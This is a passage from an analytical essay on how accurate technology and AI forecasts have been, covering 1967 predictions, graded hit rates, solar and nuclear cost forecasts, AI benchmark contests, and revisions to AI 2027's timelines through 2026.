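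But the critics' complaint is about persuasion, not the vagueness that the reply addresses. A reader in April 2025 had to decide how much to believe before any of the predictions could be tested. Precise dates made the story easier to check later, but they may also have made it more convincing at the time. The two endings don't correct for this, because both follow the same rapid progress in 2027. Hirt and Markman's results suggest that a second ending would make readers less sure of the first, so AI 2027 may leave them fairly open-minded about whether people keep control. To make readers less confident in the pace, AI 2027 would have needed an ending in which progress slowed.

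Some details are also stronger evidence about the conclusion than others. If AI automates coding later than the scenario predicts, that is evidence against its dates. If no spy ever steals a model, the story as written is false, but rapid progress is almost as likely as before. Ruth and Omar should therefore estimate a detail's likelihood ratio before she treats a wrong one as a refutation or he treats a correct one as confirmation. They could do the same for the bubble story once someone gives it dates. For example, a forecast that AI companies' revenue will fall by half before 2029 could turn out to be wrong, but a prediction that the bubble will burst eventually can't be shown wrong by any particular year.

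## The record of technology forecasts before 2021

For more than a century, forecasters have predicted when new technologies would arrive, and many of those dates have now passed. Researchers who checked the forecasts found large errors in both directions. Forecasters expected too much from nuclear power and too little from solar panels, so no single correction fits every forecast.

### A list from 1967

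In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts graded each item from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one they found baffling. About 45% of the items got an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The best included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst included human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining and generating power.

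Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates that placed these innovations before 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers a milder reading, that they only meant most items had a good chance. He leans against it because they gave a second list of 25 "less likely" items even odds, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities between 17% and 83%, so every item on the main list should have been above 83%. If they gave each item 90%, their Brier score was 0.45, far worse than if they had given each one 50%.

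About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright suggests that by 1967 computing already had a long record of falling costs and rising capability, which forecasters could simply extend. Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone who had projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics.

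A list of predicted innovations can reveal those that never came, such as Kahn and Wiener's hibernation, but not those that the forecasters failed to predict. The 45% hit rate therefore shows that Kahn and Wiener were too confident, but it can't show that they expected too much change overall.

### Hit rates and grading rules

Later researchers graded larger collections. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked whether events happened close to the year the forecaster had named. It verified 310 forecasts, according to *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026). *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the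 economy. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), ten army scientists judged forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Average grade of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Event within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
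| Mullins | 435 | Same rule | 34% at 10 years, 33% at 11–20, 36% beyond 20 |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | Average score of 0.76 |

For forecasts more than ten years ahead, the success rate is therefore 14%, about 35% or 76%, depending on who did the grading and which forecasts they graded. Much of this variation comes from the grading rules. Under the 30% rule, an event that someone in 1990 expected in 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti set no early limit, so if a weapon forecast for 2020 already worked in 2001, the forecast counted as correct. They also deleted the forecasters' caveats and, as they acknowledge, didn't count important technologies that nobody had forecast. Like Albright, they found that forecasts about information technologies were more accurate than those about physical ones, with average scores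 of 0.87 and 0.65.

The 30% rule also allows larger errors as the horizon grows. A 10-year forecast can miss by three years and still count as right, while a 30-year forecast can miss by nine. Mullins's flat hit rates therefore don't mean that people could date distant events as precisely as nearer ones. The rule also doesn't explain why Fye and colleagues found a hit rate of only 14% for long horizons. The choice of documents may explain it, since Mullins's client, the funder Open Philanthropy, had selected hers partly for their rigour. The inclusion of population forecasts, which were right 41% of the time, explains little of the gap, because the technology forecasts she assessed were right 37% of the time.

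Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's sample, 48% of forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 30% of those from scenarios and 16% of those from expert judgment. But half the quantitative successes came from a single NASA document, and nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study, so it is hard to tell whether the methods or the particular documents explain the difference.

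Mullins also concludes that every method beat a random guess, which she estimates would succeed 21% of the time. Her test doesn't support this for expert judgment, because she tested whether each method did significantly worse than guessing. After she removed outliers, the experts' success rate was 17%, which wasn't significantly lower than 21%, but that doesn't show they did better than a guess. Trends, models and scenarios did clearly beat 21%, although Muehlhauser doesn't find the random-guess benchmark convincing.

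Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, concludes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) that such records teach us little. Many forecasts are too vague to grade. For example, a central data store with "wide access" was forecast in 1964 to arrive between 1971 and 1991, but the decade it arrived depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. There is usually no simple baseline forecast for comparison, which makes it hard to tell how difficult the questions were. Forecasters also often had little reason to care about accuracy, because nobody planned to check.

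Scores also depend on who does the grading. The futurist blog Hinesight reports that its author and his colleagues rated their own forecasts about 67% accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his. Dan Luu, who graded well-known futurists' forecasts as an outsider, gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change, so the low hit rate alone is not a reason to predict that little will change. Specialists in a technology were no better at predicting its future than anyone else.

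### Solar panels, reactors and cultured meat

Solar power is the clearest case of experts underestimating progress. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of forecasting the 2019 costs of six energy technologies, asking specialists for a range of likely costs and fitting models to past costs. Some models followed Moore's law, which here means that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Others followed Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

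The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, partly because the experts tended to give narrower ranges. But the median forecasts from both methods were too high for five of the six technologies. Exponential growth bias can't explain the models' error, because both laws already assume compounding. Costs fell faster than their past trend, probably because government support and growing markets changed the whole sector. Since the technologies shared these causes, they count as fewer than six independent cases. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, makes this point in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* and notes that the test covered only one period. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament expected too much from some other climate technologies.

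The models that governments use to plan energy policy forecast costs less accurately than a simple trend did. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs fell by about 15% a year, which over a decade amounts to a fall of about 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years. If so, some may have published more cautious numbers than they believed. In 2025, *Clean technology cost projections* still described many projections as too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

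Forecasters made the opposite mistake about nuclear power. A 1967 forecast in Muehlhauser's collection had installed capacity in the European Economic Community growing from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The starting figure is so small that it must refer to nuclear plants. The forecaster readily imagined compounding growth, with capacity doubling every four and a half years for three decades. In 2000, the six countries that had been members in 1967 had roughly 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, about a quarter of the forecast.

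A forecaster could have noticed that factories make solar panels by the million, while builders adapt each large reactor to its site and to changing safety rules. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that uses this difference. Researchers ask how complex a technology is and how much customisation it needs, rather than asking experts for future costs, and then look up how quickly costs fell for similar technologies. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

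Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, also arrived later than its promoters predicted. In 2016, the Californian start-up Memphis Meats said its products would be on sale within five years. The company, now called Upside Foods, made its first sales in 2023, at one restaurant in San Francisco. Announcing an early date helps a start-up attract investors and staff. A start-up is also predicting its own work, so the planning fallacy applies. Many of the experts who underestimated solar power were judging an industry from outside. This difference may partly explain why the two groups erred in opposite directions, though three technologies are too few to establish a rule.

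### Early predictions about AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965, he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Neither of these later forecasts came true on time.

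The roboticist Hans Moravec made a different kind of error. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that matching the human brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second, and that a supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010. His hardware forecast was good, since supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but those machines couldn't do what a brain does. Moravec had extended a reliable trend and then relied on a much less certain estimate of what computers that fast could do. Anyone who converts a time horizon into a date for AGI has to make the same kind of estimate.

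Three famous forecasts are too few to show a bias. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates hadn't yet arrived. Armstrong and Sotala also found no support for the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

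Many forecasters chose a date 20 years away, perhaps because it is close enough to interest people and far enough off to spare the forecaster embarrassment. If people said "about 20 years" in the 1960s and again in the 2000s, hearing it once more has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it gives little support to either Omar or Ruth. The failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because only predictions that gave too early a date could have failed by 2012.

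### Which predictions survive

The predictions in such a database aren't a fair sample of what people believed. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes one reason. A person's view of AI depends partly on knowledge and partly on general optimism, and optimists are more likely to work in the field. Experts will therefore expect AI sooner than equally well-informed people chosen at random would. The effect should be stronger among researchers who work specifically on AGI.

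AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, compared predictions from different groups in a version of the database that Armstrong and Sotala had used. The median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than AGI researchers, and people outside all these groups gave much later ones. Dividing forecasters only into experts and non-experts, as Armstrong and Sotala did, could easily hide such differences. AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 predictions since 2000, so most of the data from that period came from groups that gave earlier dates than outsiders did.

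AI Impacts concludes that these predictions are probably too early, by something on the order of decades. But AGI researchers might give earlier dates than others because they know more, as the group partly concedes, so the gap is weaker evidence of bias than this conclusion suggests. Specialists also don't always lean towards optimism. Solar power experts had chosen their field too, and they still underestimated it. Selection also affects surveys, because people choose whether to answer.

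Selective publication also biases the record. AI Impacts (2015) argues that people are more likely to state views they think others don't hold, and that someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and an early version of the database recorded only Kurzweil's side as a prediction.

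The group also imagines ten authors who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The average date among all ten is 2050, but among those five it is 2025, although nobody has misjudged anything. The real effect seems to be much smaller, since surveys, which ask optimists and sceptics alike, gave median dates less than a decade later than public statements did.

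People also remember forecasts selectively, in ways that support opposite conclusions. Those who think AI forecasts are always too early remember Simon, while those who think experts always underestimate technology remember the *New York Times*. In October 1903, about ten weeks before the Wright brothers flew, the newspaper suggested that a flying machine might take one to ten million years. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on examples like these, with one side listing hits and the other listing misses.

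### Amara's law

Both lists fit the popular saying that we tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. People call this Amara's law after Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, in the 1970s and 1980s, but the idea is older. In 1965, the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted what he called a modern maxim, that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

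The pattern could arise when forecasters expect fast linear growth but the real growth is exponential. Suppose a technology's effect starts at 1 and doubles every five years, while an excited forecaster expects it to grow by 1 every year. After ten years, the forecast is 11 and the true effect is 4. After 30 years, the forecast is 31 and the true effect is 64. The true effect overtakes the forecast after about 23 years.

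Exponential growth bias can explain why people underestimate the long-term effect, but not why they overestimate the early effect. The true effect starts at 1 and grows by about 0.15 in the first year. Someone who extended that gain in a straight line would expect 2.5 after ten years and 5.5 after 30, which is too low both times. People may overestimate the early effect for another reason, such as seeing a working prototype and assuming that the technology is already spreading.

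The graded records don't support extending the law to dates. Applied to dates, the law would mean that events expected soon tend to come late and events expected in the distant future tend to come early. Fye and colleagues found that events came early about as often as late. Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts, with no trend as the horizon grew.

Both findings need correcting because they leave out events that hadn't happened, whose timing error can't yet be measured. Mullins's statistical analysis covered 423 forecasts, but she excluded 187 from the timing test for this reason. Some of these were numerical targets that may never be met, but a technology expected by 2000 that still didn't exist in 2018 was certainly late. Among the expert forecasts, the 19 events that did happen came six years earlier than predicted on average, which makes the experts look too cautious, but another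 39 hadn't happened. If those were counted, the long-range forecasts would tend to overestimate progress, which is the opposite of what the second half of the law implies.

Forecast dates are an imperfect test of Amara's law, which is about the size of a technology's effects. Wise found that people predicted effects less accurately than they predicted the technologies themselves, but no one has graded a large set of predictions about effects at both short and long horizons. In individual cases, experts underestimated solar power up to ten years ahead and forecasters overestimated nuclear power 30 years ahead, both the opposite of what the law predicts.

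The internet bubble fits the law better, since much of what investors expected did come later. But people usually illustrate the law with technologies that eventually succeeded, which guarantees that anyone who doubted their long-run effects was wrong. Nuclear excavation and human hibernation did not succeed, so they had no long-run effects to underestimate. The law also doesn't define when the short run ends, so in any year Ruth can quote its first half against Omar, and he can reply with the second.

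## The record of forecasts about AI since 2021

Since 2021, forecasters have made many predictions about AI that were precise enough to grade and whose dates have now passed. Most concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. AI has usually scored higher than forecasters expected. These results seem to count against Ruth's view that little will change, but many of the errors share a cause, and forecasts about AI's effects on the wider world have a more mixed record.

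### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. The entrants were professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, the best system at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the best score by June 2022 was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the forecasters expected 57% and the best system scored 68%. Both results were in the far tail of the forecasts. AI also improved slightly faster than expected at understanding videos, but more slowly than expected at classifying images altered to fool it.

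The first miss looked worse because of unlucky timing. The language model Minerva raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But they still expected AI to solve half the problems about three years later than it did.

Hypermind also limited the width of the ranges its users could give. Eli Lifland, who entered the contest and later co-wrote AI 2027, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the MMLU result. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026 without that limit. The team gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would, by 2026, beat the score it actually reached in 2022.

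An outside view might have helped the forecasters. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older benchmark, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. The reader chose this example after the fact, but a forecaster who had looked at many benchmarks that started with low scores would probably have allowed for a jump.

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own second-year forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. The Hypermind forecasters got MATH roughly right but badly underestimated MMLU again. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had already calculated that combining two published methods should give 74.2%. They were underestimating what AI could nearly do already, so the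 mistake had little to do with its future pace.

Steinhardt ranked the superforecasters below the AI experts, but compared them on only two benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues see the contests as a reason to track different kinds of forecasters on questions that resolve within six months to two years.

### The 2022 tournament

A larger test began in 2022, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts about AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. Participants also tried to persuade one another. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

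| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

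The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. If the superforecasters generally tended to underestimate technology, they should have been too pessimistic about hydrogen as well.

Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate, but even it didn't clearly beat extending the trend. These results don't show that "no change" is a good forecast for AI, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, where that rule is hard to beat. The same rule would have failed badly on the MATH benchmark.

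The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to learn whether more accurate forecasters held different views about the long-term risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk by 2100 were all close to zero. The participants were also so close in accuracy that the first 38 questions could hardly have shown who was better. Neither people who are more worried about the long-term risks nor those who are less worried can yet claim that the best short-term forecasters agree with them.

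### Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several surprises they could have learned from. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

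This group's benchmark forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. Its median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Its median forecast was also nearly exact for a test of machine-learning research. It was 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test, about 13 points too low for a test of computer use, and seven points too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest but were no more accurate.

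The group did worse on AI's effects. It expected the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Someone who started from $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold. The group also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

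In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and others with what happened.

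| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
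| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two were higher than most. Some panelists made bolder forecasts over longer periods. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030. Forecasts for FrontierMath varied greatly between forecasters. In August 2025, Todd forecast a lower score for the end of 2026 than AI Digest's respondents had correctly predicted for the end of 2025.

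Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were too optimistic, but he thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) rates famous forecasters lower. Of five prominent predictions that it counts as settled, four gave dates that were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The anonymous site selects the most prominent predictions, which tend to be bold.

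AI progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by December 2027, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Most AI researchers in a survey from late 2024 had expected such a result to take decades. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Skilled forecasters have also had to revise their opinion of AI's forecasting ability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that a year earlier he had doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting, but changed his mind after AI agents roughly matched skilled humans on a forecasting benchmark.

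Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to its old rate, so he often chose a number halfway between, even though the midpoint was less likely than either outcome. He also hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. This mistake resembles exponential growth bias, although scores can't keep doubling near the top of the scale, because they can't exceed 100%.

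Todd says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. His grading is informal, and he had argued publicly for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has an interest in the result. But he also says his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 may prove too high, which would be an error in the opposite direction. Three of his five formal LEAP forecasts fell within his ranges, and the other two were much too low.

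### AI 2027 and its authors' dates

AI 2027 had the opposite problem at first, because events lagged behind its scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the speed of real progress with the predicted speed for each quantity, and in February 2026 it put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted speed. The clearest shortfall was on SWE-benchVerified, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

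Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by first averaging within each category of prediction, but counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The score for time horizons depends on which forecast one grades. Actual progress was 66% as fast as on the graph they originally published, which contained an error, and 104% as fast as in a central run of their model. They later raised their overall estimate to about 75%, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%.

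The scenario has AI going from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting about 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, and the process starts around the end of 2027. At 80%, they become 26, and it starts in mid-2027. As Todd notes, the scenario described the course of events its authors considered the single most likely, which came earlier than their median. A somewhat slower pace therefore does not mean that their full forecast failed.

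Their dates moved earlier throughout 2026. The table shows medians for the Automated Coder, which could replace a company's software engineers. The November forecast is for a more demanding milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace even the best human researchers.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
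| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

Some of the reasons for these moves are better than others. In April, AI Futures cited METR's improved task set and the time horizons of several new systems. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. An impressive system may be good evidence, but people tend to overrate evidence of that kind.

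In August, the group added a method that doesn't use time horizons. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracts one so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the date at May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which Lifland and colleagues derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027.

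Three moves in a row towards earlier dates are only weak evidence that the forecasters were too slow to respond each time. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, three in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The ranges were also wide. In August, Lifland's ran from June 2027 at the 10th percentile to October 2070 at the 90th.

### METR's estimate of faster progress

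The November change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on its released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR also guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

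Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies that AI has multiplied research labour by much more than two. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training, and METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. The methods must therefore be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. But finding new methods also takes experiments, which use computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, with wide uncertainty, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

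Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This is close to the 1.74-fold speed-up (2 to the power 0.8) that AI would contribute to a doubling if the causes multiply. On this measure, progress was five months ahead of AI 2027. Yet less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues treat this as a failure of the model and offer several tentative explanations. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, unless developers deliberately slow down.

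A result to which a model gave such a low probability should reduce confidence in both the model and the result. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists reasons for caution. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it in the same sense, AI's contribution is a factor of only about 1.3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

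Lifland and colleagues support their new dates with several simple extrapolations, most of which point to the second half of 2027 or the first half of 2028. These extrapolations aren't independent confirmations, because several start from Anthropic's own data or its employees' impressions. If those exaggerate the speed-up, the dates based on them will all be too early.

### Benchmarks and real work

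In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the forecasters who look best on benchmarks are badly wrong about real work. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does the tasks their own staff give it. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from benchmarks put the length of task AI could complete at 33 times what OpenAI's data supported and 41 times what Google's did. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. For the most advanced systems, the extrapolated length on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies that the internal figure was about 12 minutes.

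Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability, and such estimates can be too high. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used a similar index to predict an 80% horizon of about six hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In October, Todd was still describing six hours as on track for the end of the year. A six-hour horizon would still be about 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, compared with 133 times for 26.7 hours.

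A 30-fold gap is consistent with METR's warnings that its tasks are tidier than most work and that time horizons can be tens of times shorter outside software. Naam credits METR with recognising the problem, and Kinniment and colleagues published their warning about measurement the day before his essay appeared.

Impossible tasks can also greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of the tasks that staff give to AI can't be done, perhaps because a file is missing. The AI then has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it may manage only on very short tasks. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length. Naam lists this among the objections to his argument, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies whose data he used.

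For timelines, how much shorter horizons are on real work matters less than how much more slowly they grow. If they were 33 times shorter but doubled every four months, they would trail the benchmarks by five doublings, or 20 months. Omar could accept that and move his dates back by less than two years. But Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months of data from one company are too little to tell whether it will, and Naam is right that Anthropic could help by publishing its own figures.

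Naam's objection means that forecasters who underestimated AI's scores on MATH or FrontierMath didn't necessarily underestimate how useful AI would be. But AI Digest's respondents, LEAP's superforecasters and AI 2027 all predicted too little AI revenue, which is some evidence that they did underestimate its usefulness, because customers pay for AI's help with real work. AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

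Forecasts that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now have held up. This does little to separate Ruth's view from Omar's, because someone with very short timelines could have made the same forecast, as Todd did alongside his argument for AGI by 2030. AI companies' surprisingly high revenue doesn't contradict these forecasts, because even $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of the world's output, too little to change growth noticeably.

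### Bias, overprecision or a change of trend

The AI misses are weaker evidence of a bias towards slowness than they seem, because they may share a cause. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four occurring would be about 1 in 32,000. But an advance in language models raises scores on many tests at once, and Epoch AI suggests that a single underlying capability may explain why benchmark scores tend to rise together. If one cause decided all four outcomes, the chance of all four occurring would be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities.

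How strongly the tournament favours AI experts over superforecasters also depends on whether the outcomes were independent. If they were, the experts' forecasts imply a probability of about 1 in 500 for the combined result, 65 times the probability implied by the superforecasters' forecasts. If the outcomes had a single cause, the ratio would be only about four. The true ratio is somewhere in between, probably nearer to four. The contests also overlap, since Steinhardt's entrants and the tournament's participants both forecast performance on MATH and MMLU.

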